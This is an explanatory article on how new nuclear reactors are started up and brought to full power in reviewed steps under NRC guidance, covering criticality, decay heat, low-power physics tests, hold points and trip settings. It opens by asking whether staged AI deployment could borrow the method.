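# Startup testing and stepwise power increases in new reactor designs, and whether AI deployment can copy them

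## How a reactor is started, and why its power is raised in steps

A nuclear power reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, which produces steam that drives a generator. The owner of a newly built reactor brings it to full power through a written series of tests called the initial test program. The program begins before there is any fuel in the plant, continues through the first chain reaction at almost no power, and ends with power ascension, a planned climb from low power to full power. During the climb, operators hold the plant steady at a set of fixed power levels, called plateaus, and test it at each one. At some plateaus, they may not raise power further until named people have reviewed and approved the results. In the United States, the usual template for the program is Regulatory Guide 1.68, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

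Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems also release some new systems in steps, to a few users first and to more later. It is an open question whether the reactor method, with its limits written in advance and its stops for review, could govern those steps too.

### The chain reaction and the number k

Most power reactors use uranium dioxide fuel, in pellets inside thin metal tubes called cladding. When a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus may split. This fission releases heat, two lighter atoms that are usually radioactive (the fission products), and two or three new neutrons. Some of the new neutrons split other nuclei. The rest leak out of the core or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split.

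Engineers express the balance between these fates as one number, the multiplication factor k. *Neutron multiplication factor*, a University of Idaho textbook chapter, defines k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. When k is below 1, the reaction dies away and the reactor is subcritical. When k is above 1, the reaction grows and the reactor is supercritical. When k is exactly 1, the reaction continues at a steady rate and the reactor is critical, a term that doesn't imply danger.

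Because neutron generations are short, power changes quickly even when k is only slightly above or below 1. In an example from a teaching text on nuceng.ca (2004), 100 neutrons with a k of 1.05 become 13,150 after 100 generations, a 131-fold rise in about a tenth of a second. With a k of 0.95, they fall to one in about 90 generations. No operator could control a 131-fold rise that fast, and in practice k stays much closer to 1 while power is rising. Control is also easier because slightly under one percent of the neutrons are released seconds late. As long as the reactor needs those neutrons to stay critical, its power changes slowly enough for people and machinery to respond.

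Operators change k mainly with control rods, which contain material that absorbs neutrons, so withdrawing the rods raises k and inserting them lowers it. The coolant, which is ordinary water in nearly all American power reactors, carries heat away from the fuel. In those reactors the water is also the moderator, the material that slows neutrons, since slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones. If an instrument reads past a preset value, called the trip set point, an automatic protection system sends the control rods into the core within seconds and stops the chain reaction. This is called a trip, or scram.

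A reactor can be critical at any power, because k depends only on whether the number of neutrons is changing, not on how many there are. A watt of heat takes about 31 billion fissions a second, and a large core at its full power of 3,400 million watts takes about a hundred billion billion, but k is 1 in both cases. A recent example at the low end is the test reactor that Aalo Atomics brought to criticality at Idaho National Laboratory on July 4, 2026. POWER (2026), a trade magazine, reported that its core has the same full-scale components as the company's commercial design, and that the U.S. Department of Energy called the event a "zero-power" demonstration. The plant Aalo means to build next is meant to produce 30 megawatts of heat.

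To approach that first criticality, crews put a neutron source in or near the core and watch the detectors as they add fuel or withdraw rods. A subcritical core multiplies the source's neutrons by about 1/(1 − k), so a k of 0.95 gives twenty times as many and a k of 0.99 a hundred times. The counts therefore climb more steeply as the core nears criticality, and the crew can predict the fuel loading or rod position at which it will become critical and compare that with the designers' calculation. Aalo's crew did this, adding fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel) in increments and checking the detector readings against the model.

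### How heat feeds back on the reaction

At a few watts, the fuel stays at the temperature of the room or water around it, and heat from fission has no noticeable effect on the chain reaction. At a higher power level, which NRC training material calls the "point of adding heat", fission starts to warm the core measurably. Above that level, the reactor's own temperature changes k.

Two effects do the most to slow the chain reaction as a water-cooled core heats up. Hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons in uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which mostly does not split. Physicists call this Doppler broadening. Hotter water expands, leaving fewer molecules between the fuel rods to slow the neutrons, so neutrons travel further and more of them leak out. Boiling makes this second effect much stronger because a steam bubble holds hardly any water. Engineers measure each effect with a reactivity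 coefficient, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993) defines as the amount by which reactivity (how far k is from 1) changes for a given change in a condition such as temperature or steam content.

The sign of the coefficient determines how the plant responds to a small disturbance. Suppose that each degree Celsius of warming in the fuel lowers k by 0.00002, which is about the right size for uranium fuel. If a rod drifts out a little and power starts to climb, the fuel warms, k falls back to 1, and the power levels off at a somewhat higher value without anyone touching a control. With a positive coefficient, the warming would instead raise k further, which would increase the power and warm the fuel even more. In a 1988 rule, the NRC wrote that positive coefficients for steam and water temperature played a central role in the Chernobyl accident.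 It added that they are generally absent in American reactors, and that where they do occur, their effect is too limited to cause a serious power surge.

Feedback also makes a core behave differently at full power than at five percent, because its fuel is hundreds of degrees hotter. By the figure above, 500 degrees of warming lowers k by 0.01, which operators must offset by withdrawing rods or diluting the boron, a neutron absorber that many plants dissolve in the water. Moving the rods changes where in the core the heat is produced. A measurement at five percent is therefore good evidence about the fuel, the rods and the instruments, but weaker evidence about how they will act together when hot.

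The hottest spot in the core sets the thermal margin, the gap between the fuel's present heat load and the load at which damage could begin. Water cools a fuel rod well as long as small bubbles form on the rod and break away. Above a certain heat load, steam can cover the rod's metal cladding, and the cladding's temperature jumps because steam removes heat far less well than water does. Suppose the designers expect the hottest spot to run at 2 times the core's average heat load, but it actually runs at 2.6 times. At 5 percent power, that spot puts out 13 percent of the average full-power load, and the fuel is unharmed. At full power, the same error could use up the margin. A crew can find the error while it is still harmless by mapping the neutrons across the core at low power. They have to map them again at higher power because feedback will have changed the pattern.

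### The heat that a trip does not stop

After a trip stops the chain reaction, the fission products already in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter from a training handbook, puts this decay heat at roughly 7 percent of the previous power at the moment of shutdown, so a 1,000-megawatt reactor still produces about 70 megawatts. If nothing carries that heat away, the fuel heats up until it melts.

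How much there is depends on how hard the reactor has run and for how long. The usual hand formula for it is

P(t) = 0.0622 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where P₀ is the power before shutdown, T the time for which the reactor ran at that power, and t the time since shutdown, with both times in seconds. It bears the names of the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, although a note in Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* reports that the papers which one handbook cites for it do not appear to contain it.

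Suppose a core that produces 3,400 megawatts of heat, a common size for a large plant, has run for 30 days and tripped an hour ago. Then t is 3,600 seconds and T is 2,592,000 seconds. The first term in the bracket is 0.1944 and the second is 0.0521. Their difference, 0.1423, multiplied by 0.0622 gives 0.00885, so the decay heat is a little under one percent of the power before the trip. That is 30.1 megawatts if the core ran at full power, or 1.5 megawatts if it ran at five percent, where P₀ is 170 megawatts.

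| Time since the trip | After 30 days at full power | After 30 days at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 82 MW | 4.1 MW |
| 1 hour | 30 MW | 1.5 MW |
| 10 hours | 15 MW | 0.75 MW |
| 1 day | 11 MW | 0.54 MW |

These figures are estimates. Hokkaido University (2025) gives the same expression under the name Borst-Wheeler, with a constant of 0.066, which would make the two answers 31.9 and 1.6 megawatts. It found that the expression agreed well with a detailed simulation of uranium fuel. Argonne National Laboratory expects formulas of this family to overestimate, by a factor of two at most. For licensing work, engineers use longer sums. The American standard, as Argonne's *Decay Heat* describes it, has 23 terms for each of four fissionable isotopes. For runs of equal length, the ratio between the two columns is 20 to 1 whatever the constant, because the formula's result is proportional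 to power.

### Why a low step is a safer place to find a fault

The NRC relied on this arithmetic in a contested decision. Its *Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements for Nuclear Power Plant Fuel Loading* (1988) confirmed that a new plant could load fuel and test at up to five percent power before the government had reviewed most of the emergency plans for the surrounding area. The NRC received nearly 1,700 comments, about two to one in favor. Most came from New Englanders thinking of the Seabrook plant, which was still being licensed.

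The agency gave three reasons. First, the stock of the fission products that matter most to public health is about 20 times smaller after steady running at 5 percent power than at full power. It is smaller still in practice because low-power testing is short, with tests near the top of the range, at 3 or 4 percent, taking a day or two. Second, the cooling systems have far less heat to remove. Ten hours after a typical pressurized-water reactor had lost its coolant, a flow of under 10 gallons a minute would remove the decay heat, and ordinary supply pumps can provide that. (This is consistent with the table, since boiling off about 5 gallons a minute would absorb 0.75 megawatts.) Third, accidents develop more slowly, so even in an unlikely accident that ended in a release, there would be at least ten more hours to act.

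One commenter objected that biologically significant fission products reach substantial amounts within eight to forty days even at five percent power, and that new crews on new equipment are more likely to run into trouble. The NRC conceded both points. Iodine-131, one of the most dangerous products, has a half-life of eight days, so a core at constant power holds half of its eventual stock after eight days and 97 percent after forty. But the eventual stock is proportional to power, so after forty days at five percent a core holds slightly less than a twentieth of the iodine it would hold after a long run at full power. The gap is much wider for long-lived products such as cesium-137, because their stock grows with power multiplied by time.

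Another commenter asked how the agency could call low power safe when the Chernobyl reactor was at low power when it exploded. Besides the difference in feedback, the NRC answered that the Chernobyl reactor had previously run at full power and so held a far larger stock of fission products. P₀ in the formula is likewise the power at which the core has been running, so a well-used reactor turned down to five percent still holds more fission products than a new one at that power. The protection from a low-power step therefore applies to the first increase in power and shrinks with every week of operation at higher levels.

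The argument is entirely about the consequences of a fault. The NRC accepted that a new plant is more likely to have undiscovered defects when it is at five percent power. But it is better for a fault to appear then, when there is little heat and radioactivity and plenty of time to respond. Repairs are simpler too. The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), the fourth revision of Regulatory Guide 1.68, notes that a plant can correct design and construction problems more readily if it has built up as few fission products as possible by the time the problems appear. The guide also has a rule that tests should be ordered so that plant safety never depends entirely on untested equipment.

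### Who does what, and what counts as first of a kind

In the United States, the company licensed to run the plant (the licensee) also runs the tests. It writes the procedures and, with help from the firms that designed the plant, sets in advance the value each test result must meet (the acceptance criterion). Its own designated people judge the results. The NRC reviews the test plan as part of licensing, expects to receive the approved procedures about 60 days before the licensee uses them, and sends inspectors. Its regulatory guides are advice about what its staff will accept, and a company may propose another way to meet the regulations. The NRC controls the licence, and therefore the conditions under which the licensee may operate.

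The Department of Energy can also authorize test reactors. In the summer of 2026, Aalo's reactor and three others that it had authorized, instead of the NRC, reached criticality within about a month of each other. Aalo's commercial plant will still need the NRC's authorization.

A reactor is first of a kind when it relies on something that no operating plant has shown to work. The 2013 guide applies the label to individual systems, structures and components that are new, unique or special in design, so an otherwise familiar water-cooled plant can have a first-of-a-kind cooling system. The designs that differ most from familiar plants are what the NRC's *Glossary* calls advanced reactors, which are cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid metal and sometimes use quite different fuel. The agency wants applicants to identify the extra tests for first-of-a-kind features early, because some of these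 features can be fully tested only in the finished plant, after fuel loading. It also allows for a prototype plant, which matches the standard design in size and features, sells its electricity like any other plant, and may have additional safety equipment to protect the staff and the public during testing.

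## The written test program, from finished construction to low power

### Where the program comes from

Owners of American reactors raised power in steps before anyone had written a standard program for it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors until the NRC took over in 1975, could license an early power station for less power than its equipment could deliver and raise the limit later. Yankee Rowe, a small pressurized-water plant in Massachusetts that started up in 1960, reached its final rating this way as its owner gained experience with the core. Those steps were part of Yankee Rowe's licence and did not apply to other plants.

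In 1970 the AEC added eighteen quality-assurance criteria to 10 CFR 50, the main federal rules for nuclear plants. Criterion XI, on test control, requires licensees to identify every test needed to show that safety equipment will work in service, but it does not list the tests. Licensees must run those tests from written procedures that include the limits in the design documents, then record and evaluate the results.

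Regulatory Guide 1.68 set out a test program in November 1973. The NRC revised it in January 1977, August 1978, March 2007 and June 2013. The 1978 version remained in effect for more than 28 years, during which American companies ordered almost no new reactors. The 2013 revision added tests for new designs, including design qualification tests, which show that a new kind of safety feature performs as its designers predicted.

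### What is law and what is advice

Two regulations make the test program part of a licence application. Under 10 CFR 50.34(b)(6)(iii), a company that wants an operating licence must include "Plans for preoperational testing and initial operations" in its final safety analysis report, the document that sets out the design and the case for its safety. The same phrase appears in 10 CFR 52.79(a)(28) for a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. Neither regulation specifies power levels, count rates or hold points, which come from the guide and are only advice.

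In practice the guide is more binding than that. An applicant has to show that its test phases agree with the guide or justify each exception. Whatever it writes in its safety analysis report becomes a commitment, and NRC inspectors check the tests against it. The agency can also make a test a condition of the licence, as it did at some new plants for valves opened by a small explosive charge. A company that has committed to a stop at 50 percent power can't skip it because the guide was optional when the company applied.

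The NRC doesn't require existing licence holders to adopt new revisions, so old versions stay in use for a long time. Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which describes a large pressurized-water reactor with an unusual emergency cooling system, uses the test list in the 1978 revision. The first American AP1000 started up in 2023, ten years after the current revision came out.

The guide covers only water-cooled plants. Developers of other types have had their own licensing framework since March 2026, when the NRC finalized Part 53, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

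In 2023 the NRC staff reviewed the guide and found no fault with its technical content, but decided to revise it again. They expected one or two applications in the next several years, wanted the test guidance in a single document, and needed to catch up with newer international standards. They planned to incorporate two companion guides, on shutting a plant down from outside the control room and on compressed-air systems, and to publish a draft by the end of June 2024. The revision had not appeared by December 2025, when the NRC's list, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, still showed the 2013 text as current.

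The regulations behind the guide may change before the guide does. In July 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page proposal covering much of reactor licensing. That proposal was probably still pending in October, when the NRC finalized a narrower rule that lets applicants reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. The agency called the narrower rule the first major change to its reactor regulations since a presidential order to speed up licensing, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC is also changing its instructions to inspectors. In February 2026 it deleted older chapters of its manual for inspecting new reactors, according to a bulletin from the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Publishes Initial Revisions to New Nuclear Construction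 Inspection Program Guidance* (2026).

### Six objectives

The NRC gives the program six main objectives:

1. to add assurance that the design is adequate;
2. to validate the engineers' analytical models of the plant, as far as practical;
3. to verify that the assumptions behind predictions of upsets and accidents are correct, or wrong only in the safe direction;
4. to provide assurance that the builders made and installed the equipment as designed;
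5. to familiarize the operating and technical staff with the plant;
6. to find out by trial use whether the operating and emergency procedures are adequate.

Much of the safety case rests on the second and third of these. Crews test a new power plant by causing mild events, such as stopping a pump or disconnecting the generator, rather than by breaking its largest coolant pipe. They then compare the plant's response with the model's predictions. If the predictions are accurate, engineers have better grounds for trusting the same model about a broken pipe. This inference is reasonable, but it is still an extrapolation, because a model can be accurate for a stopped pump and miss something that matters only when a pipe breaks.

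The last two objectives concern the operators. As far as possible, they test and correct the emergency procedures before fuel loading. They also practise the procedures on the plant's training simulator.

The NRC wants each item tested in proportion to its importance for safety, partly to keep the cost reasonable, so the emergency cooling pumps are tested more thoroughly than the lighting.

### Testing without fuel

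Before the test program begins, builders flush the pipes, check the wiring, calibrate the instruments and run each component. Preoperational testing starts when a system is essentially complete, meaning that no unfinished work could affect the results. The NRC notes that earlier plants typically allowed at least nine months for this testing, then at least three months from fuel loading to full power, and it expects a company that plans much less to explain why. *Initial Plant Test Program* (1996), a draft of the NRC's instructions for staff who review test plans, gives the same two figures as minimums.

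The test program is long partly because new equipment often fails early, from manufacturing defects, rough handling or installation mistakes. The NRC calls these run-in failures. Crews therefore run equipment until its temperatures and pressures settle, so that a weak bearing, for example, fails before fuel is loaded.

The guide's list of systems to test runs to about twenty pages and ranges from the reactor vessel to the cranes. The cranes must hold 125 percent of their rated load while stationary, then undergo a full operational test at 100 percent. Crews test the system that trips the reactor by measuring the response time of every protection channel, including the sensor, and trying every combination of signals that should cause a trip. They also cut the power to see whether the equipment fails in the safe direction.

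The AP1000 test program includes a simple example of an acceptance criterion. Crews fill the reactor's cooling system with cold water and raise the pressure in stages, checking for leaks at each one. If a weld, pipe wall or valve body leaks, the test fails, and crews must repair the leak and start again. They can repair a leak past a valve's seat or packing later, as long as the test pump can hold the pressure. The designers wrote these rules before testing began, so crews don't have to decide during the test which leaks matter.

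Hot functional tests come near the end. The plant runs at its working temperature and pressure without nuclear fuel, heated by electric heaters and by the main coolant pumps, which warm the water as they churn it. In the AP1000 program, the cooling system must run at full flow for at least 240 hours before fuel loading, and the water must be at 515°F (268°C) or hotter for at least half of that time. Crews check that the pipes have room to expand as they heat up, operate valves against real steam pressure, measure leakage and look for vibration. The operators run the plant using the procedures they will later use with fuel.

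These tests can't reproduce neutrons, fission products or a heat source as strong as a working core. Some steam-driven equipment therefore can't be tested until the reactor itself makes the steam.

### Permission to load fuel

Under Part 50, the older licensing route, a company first gets a construction permit, then applies for an operating licence once it has built much of the plant. The NRC can look at the plant before deciding whether to license its operation. Under Part 52, the NRC can issue a combined licence before construction, so it has to check later whether the finished plant matches the one it licensed.

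It does so through inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, or ITAAC. This list, approved in advance and written into the licence, sets out what the licensee must check and what result it must get. In a made-up entry, the design commitment might be that a backup tank can supply the core with water. The test would be for a crew to open the valve and measure the flow, and the acceptance criterion would be a flow of at least 1,000 gallons a minute. The licensee must meet every entry before it loads fuel. NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* has separate sections on ITAAC for subjects including piping, electrical systems, control-room design, emergency planning and security hardware.

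Many ITAAC tests are also preoperational tests, and the licensee records one result under both programs. NRC inspectors check a sample chosen by risk. They also read test procedures in advance, but the NRC states that this isn't approval.

The ITAAC cover only the testing done before fuel is loaded. Closing the main steam valves against full steam flow, disconnecting the generator at full power and measuring how the control rods affect the chain reaction all require a core in the vessel, so these tests belong to the startup test program. The strictest control, under which a missed criterion keeps the fuel out of the reactor, therefore applies only while a nuclear accident is impossible. After fuel loading, the controls are the licensee's commitments, the conditions in its licence and its own reviews of the results.

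### Loading the core

Fuel loading is the first time a chain reaction could start by mistake, and it happens with the vessel open and people working above it. In a pressurized-water reactor, the main protection is boron dissolved in the water. Before loading an AP1000, crews check the boron concentration and shut off every source of unborated water that could lower it.

The NRC recommends that a senior licensed operator with no other duties supervise fuel loading, and that at least two people be present wherever someone is handling fuel. It also recommends that nobody normally work more than 12 hours in 24 when working consecutive days. The control room and the loading station keep a voice line open. At least two neutron detectors must be working in a pressurized-water reactor, or three in a boiling-water reactor, and one of them should be audible in the control room. If the crew can move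 the control rods during loading, it sets the trip for high neutron levels at no more than about 1 percent of full power.

Crews add the fuel assemblies in a fixed order and check by eye that each one sits correctly. In the AP1000 program, they also read the detectors during and after each insertion and compare the change with calculations or records from earlier loadings. The procedure must include conditions for stopping, such as an unexpected detector reading, a dead detector, a lost voice line or a fault in the emergency boron system. It must also state whose approval the crew needs to resume.

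Once the core is complete, crews drop the control rods and time their fall in cold and hot water, with the coolant flowing and with it still. The acceptance criterion has to allow for measurement error. If the accident analysis assumes that a rod falls in 2.5 seconds and the timing equipment can be wrong by 0.1 second, the slowest passing result is 2.4 seconds.

The NRC also says crews should retest a rod, for instance by dropping it three more times, if its drop time is within the limit but more than two standard deviations from the rest. If the rods average 1.80 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.05, a rod that takes 1.93 seconds should be retested even though it is well within the 2.4-second limit. It may be rubbing on something, and crews should find that out before the chain reaction starts.

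### Predicting criticality from the count rate

The neutron count grows as 1/(1 − k), so it climbs towards infinity as the core nears criticality, and crews can't easily use it for predictions. Its inverse, however, falls towards zero. The NRC wants crews to plot this inverse multiplication during fuel loading and again during the approach to first criticality.

The crew takes a count rate C₀ at the start and divides it by each later count rate C:

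1/M = C₀ / C = (1 − k) / (1 − k₀)

where k₀ is the multiplication factor at the start. The strength of the source and the sensitivity of the detector cancel out, so the crew doesn't need to know either. They cancel only if the source and detector stay where they are, and the crew must adjust the plot whenever it moves one of them.

The count rates below are invented, but the method is real. A pressurized-water reactor has its fuel loaded, its control rods withdrawn, and enough boron in the water to keep k at about 0.95. The crew replaces borated water with pure water in steps, waiting at each step for the mixture to become uniform before counting neutrons. The designers have calculated that the core will become critical at 1,010 parts per million (ppm) of boron, and the procedure allows a difference of 50 ppm either way.

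| Boron (ppm) | Counts per second | 1/M | Predicted critical boron (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 20.0 | 1.000 | none yet |
| 1,400 | 24.7 | 0.810 | 974 |
| 1,300 | 32.6 | 0.613 | 987 |
| 1,200 | 48.3 | 0.414 | 992 |
| 1,100 | 95.0 | 0.211 | 997 |
| 1,050 | 185.0 | 0.108 | 997 |

Each prediction comes from a straight line through the latest two points. Between 1,200 and 1,100 ppm, for example, 1/M fell by 0.2036. At that rate, the remaining 0.2105 would take another 103 ppm, so the line reaches zero at 997 ppm, where the core will go critical. The crew can predict this while 1/M is still 0.211 and k is only about 0.99.

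The early predictions were wrong in the unsafe direction. A crew that relied on the prediction of 974 ppm would have reached criticality 23 ppm sooner than it expected. Small steps protect against this. In the table, no step after the first covers more than half the distance to the latest prediction, so an error of that size could not have made the core critical unexpectedly.

The plot also shows when a core differs from its design. If the second reading had been 30 counts per second instead of 24.7, 1/M would be 0.667 and the line would reach zero at 1,200 ppm, 190 ppm from the designers' figure. The fuel might be more enriched than the drawings show, or the boron measurement might be off. In either case, the crew would see the discrepancy after one step, while the core was still 200 ppm of boron away from criticality.

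### The first chain reaction

Before the crew approaches criticality, it closes the containment, the strong building around the reactor, and sets the high-neutron trips to their lowest values, about 5 to 20 percent of full power. The NRC recommends that the crew withdraw the rods in the same order as in later startups. If the crew will reach criticality by removing boron, it should withdraw the rods first. A trip can only drop rods that are out of the core, so withdrawing them first leaves the most absorber ready to fall when k is closest to 1.

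The detectors must register at least half a count per second before the startup begins. At that rate a crew needs 200 seconds to collect 100 counts, and because neutrons arrive at random, the result can easily be off by 10 percent. With fewer counts the crew would have trouble telling a core producing few neutrons from a broken detector. The signal must also be more than twice the noise, so that noise makes up less than a third of the reading. Steady noise hides part of the rise in the true count, making criticality look further away than it is.

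Operators limit how fast power rises by keeping the reactor period above about 30 seconds. The period is the time in which power multiplies by e, about 2.72, so with a 30-second period power grows about 7.4-fold in a minute. Engineers also state the limit as a startup rate of less than one decade, or tenfold increase, per minute. With ordinary uranium fuel, a 30-second period means a k of about 1.0015. At a k of about 1.0065, the reactor would no longer depend on the neutrons that fission releases seconds late, and operators could not control it. The limit therefore keeps k less than a quarter of the way from 1 to that point. At the boron strength in the example, the limit corresponds to a boron concentration about 15 ppm below the critical one.

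If the reactor goes critical at a boron level or rod position other than the predicted one, the crew has to follow written instructions for that case. The NRC wants those instructions written beforehand, along with the prediction.

### Below 5 percent power

Low-power tests normally take place below 5 percent of full power. Crews measure the nuclear properties of the core and finish the equipment tests that needed more heat than the hot functional tests could supply.

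Low power suits the nuclear measurements because fission barely warms the core, so its temperature changes only when the crew changes it. To measure the temperature coefficient, the crew warms or cools the whole system by a few degrees and observes how k responds. To measure the strength of a group of control rods, the crew can insert them slowly while removing boron to keep the reactor critical. The amount of boron removed shows how many neutrons the rods absorb. At full power, heat feedback would make these effects hard to separate.

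The rod measurement helps show whether a trip will keep the reactor shut down. The NRC wants licensees to confirm that it will, even if the strongest rod sticks outside the core. Suppose, again with invented figures, that all the rods together lower k by 0.080 and the strongest accounts for 0.014. The others still lower k by 0.066. After a trip from full power, the fuel and water cool, and the feedback that held k down now raises it by 0.030, leaving a shutdown margin of 0.036. If the tests showed that all the rods together lowered k by only 0.060, the margin would be 0.016, and the designers would have to consider whether the plant could operate as planned.

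Crews also map the neutrons across the core, which can reveal a fuel assembly in the wrong place, fuel of the wrong enrichment or a control rod that has come loose from its drive. The map could also expose a hot spot while it is still harmless. The instruments inside some cores aren't sensitive enough to produce a good map at such low power, so the NRC lets those licensees make it at higher power, which gives them less early protection.

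No single type of detector covers the whole range from a few counts per second to full power, so plants use several types in succession. Crews check that the detectors' ranges overlap, since a gap would leave operators unable to monitor power as it rose. They also test the steam-driven safety pumps, the main steam valves at full temperature, and the systems that remove decay heat.

The licensee must evaluate and approve all the low-power results before raising power further. Above 5 percent, the licensee raises power in plateaus, with hold points between them.

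### Three rules for the order of tests

Much of the sequence so far follows from the rule that plant safety must never depend entirely on untested equipment. Crews test the trip signals before there is fuel, time the rods before the core is critical, and try the decay-heat systems before the fuel has produced much decay heat. Under the NRC's 1996 review plan, licensees should, as far as practicable, finish testing all equipment that they rely on in accidents before they exceed 25 percent power.

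The word "entirely" matters because some equipment meets its real working conditions only at full power. A licensee can't test the main steam valves against full flow without first producing full flow. The wording allows this test because, when the valves close, the plant also has the trip system and the relief valves, which crews have already tried at lower power.

Crews must also stay within analysed conditions, because the NRC doesn't want tests outside the range of assumptions in the plant's accident analysis. If the analysis assumes at least two running coolant pumps, the crew may not try one pump to see what happens. This rule prevents improvised experiments, but it also means the tests can't reveal errors in the analysis that appear only outside that range, where the models are least certain. Designers have to get that evidence from scale models, separate test facilities or, for unusual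 designs, a prototype plant with extra protection.

A test result also stops being valid when the system changes. If a pump is repaired, modified or handed back to the builders, the licensee needs controls to make sure that someone tests it again. Tests themselves alter the plant, because crews fit temporary wires, bypass interlocks and leave valves in unusual positions. A forgotten bypass could disable the protection that the test had just proved. The NRC therefore wants each procedure to list every temporary arrangement and include the steps for undoing it.

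## Raising power to 100 percent

Once the licensee has approved the low-power results, its operators raise power in a few large steps. The NRC recommends major tests at about 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of full power. For a pressurized-water reactor, it also recommends hold points at about 25, 50 and 75 percent, at least. At each hold point, the licensee's designated people must approve the results.

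Licensees adapt these levels to their plants. Callaway, a pressurized-water reactor in Missouri rated at 3,411 megawatts of heat, started up in 1984. *Callaway Plant Startup Report* (Adam, Keating and colleagues, 1985) lists the dates on which the plant first reached each level. Callaway's first level was 30 percent instead of 25, and it had an extra level at 90 percent.

| Event at Callaway | Date in 1984 | Days since the previous event |
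|---|---|---|
| Fuel loading begins | June 13 | |
| First criticality | October 2 | 111 |
| 30 percent power | October 28 | 26 |
| 50 percent | November 5 | 8 |
| 75 percent | November 23 | 18 |
| 90 percent | November 28 | 5 |
| 100 percent | December 3 | 5 |
| Release for normal operation | December 19 | 16 |

A crew has to wait to take some measurements after reaching a new power level. One fission product, xenon-135, absorbs neutrons far more strongly than the others, and its amount takes about two days to settle after a change in power. Until then, k and the pattern of heat across the core keep changing, so a map of that pattern made an hour after the plant reaches 50 percent will be out of date the next day.

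In a boiling-water reactor, a plateau is a combination of power and coolant flow. Operators can raise power without moving a control rod by pumping water through the core faster, which sweeps out steam bubbles and leaves more water to slow the neutrons. At half power, the fuel is closer to damage with slow flow than with full flow. The NRC therefore wants hold points at suitable combinations of power and flow, and leaves the licensee to propose them.

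Several documents include the rule that testing should move to the next power plateau only after acceptable results at the present one. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* has a hold point at every stage of the ascent. The international standards body ISO (2022) added a subclause to its standard on startup physics tests to make the rule clear, perhaps because some users of the first edition, published four years earlier, had found it unclear.

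### Eleven operations at each plateau

The NRC lists eleven operations that the overall test plan should typically require as power rises:

1. Run the tests scheduled for that level.
2. Check that the neutrons are spread evenly around the core, and that their distribution from top to bottom is as expected.
3. Measure the reactor's power from the heat it delivers, adjust the neutron detectors to match, and check that the detector ranges overlap.
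4. Just before raising power, reset the high-neutron trip to no more than 20 percent beyond the next level.
5. Survey the plant's systems for readings outside the expected values.
6. Look for unexpected radioactivity in the plant's fluids and in what it releases.
7. Check the reactor's cooling system and the emergency systems for leaks.
8. In a pressurized-water reactor, check for leaks through the steam generators, where reactor water heats separate water to make steam.
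9. Check that the main steam pipes have not begun to resonate.
10. Watch for vibration in the pipes and the parts inside the reactor, and reduce power if the data show that they might reach a structural limit.
11. Review the completed tests, project the thermal margins to the trip set point for the next level, and obtain management's approval to go up.

Several of these checks are for faults that grow with power. Radioactivity in the reactor water can mean that a fuel rod's cladding has a hole. Steam moves faster through the pipes as power rises, and above a certain speed it can produce a steady tone in a side branch, as blowing across the top of a bottle does. The resulting pressure waves can shake valves and, in a boiling-water reactor, the steam dryer above the core.

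The power measurement in the third operation matters because neutron detectors don't measure heat. NRC training material distinguishes thermal power, the rate at which fission produces heat, from neutron power, which the nuclear instruments measure. In a pressurized-water reactor, the main detectors sit outside the core and register only neutrons that leak out. The number that leak out at a given power depends on the fuel and the position of the rods.

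The crew therefore calculates the thermal power from the steam side of the plant. In an invented example, 872 kilograms of water enter the steam generators every second, and each kilogram absorbs 1.95 megajoules as it turns to steam. The reactor is then delivering 1,700 megawatts, or 50 percent of a 3,400-megawatt rating. If the neutron detectors read 46.5 percent, the crew adjusts them to read 50.

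Without that correction, a trip set at 90 percent would not occur until the real power was about 97 percent. A broadly similar mistake happened at North Anna, a plant in Virginia, after its staff reloaded the core in a way that let fewer neutrons leak out. When fewer neutrons reach the detectors, power looks lower than it is. In *Improper Settings of Intermediate Range (IR) High Flux Trip Setpoints* (1983), the NRC warned every holder of an operating licence or construction permit that high-neutron trips at North Anna had been set wrongly.

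### Setting the trip for the next level

During the first approach to criticality, the high-neutron trips are at their lowest settings. The crew raises these settings one plateau at a time, just before each power increase. If a fault makes power climb, the trip stops the rise not far above the level the crew has approved.

The NRC's limit of "20 percent beyond" the next level has two possible meanings. For a move from 50 to 75 percent power, it could mean 90 percent (a fifth more than 75) or 95 percent (20 percentage points more). The first follows ordinary usage, but the guide gives its other power levels as percentages of full power, which points to the second. The first reading would also set the limit for the 25 percent plateau at 30 percent, leaving only five points for normal fluctuations and instrument error. Both readings give 120 percent for full power, where the plant's technical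 specifications (the operating limits attached to its licence) normally set a lower figure, commonly about 109 percent in Westinghouse pressurized-water reactors. For the move to 75 percent, the licensee has to write one number into its procedure, and 90 percent satisfies both readings.

The eleventh operation uses two thermal margins to check whether the fuel would still be safe if power rose to that trip.

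The first is the departure from nucleate boiling ratio, or DNBR. Nucleate boiling is the small-bubble boiling that cools a fuel rod well. It ends when the heat flux, the heat passing through each square metre of cladding, reaches a value called the critical heat flux, and

DNBR = critical heat flux ÷ actual heat flux

A ratio of 2 means the heat flux at that spot could double, with the water conditions unchanged, before steam covered the rod. Engineers use the lowest ratio anywhere in the core, and they set the limit above 1 because the formulas for critical heat flux are approximate. For boiling-water reactors they use the critical power ratio, which is the power at which part of a fuel assembly would lose its normal cooling, divided by the assembly's actual power.

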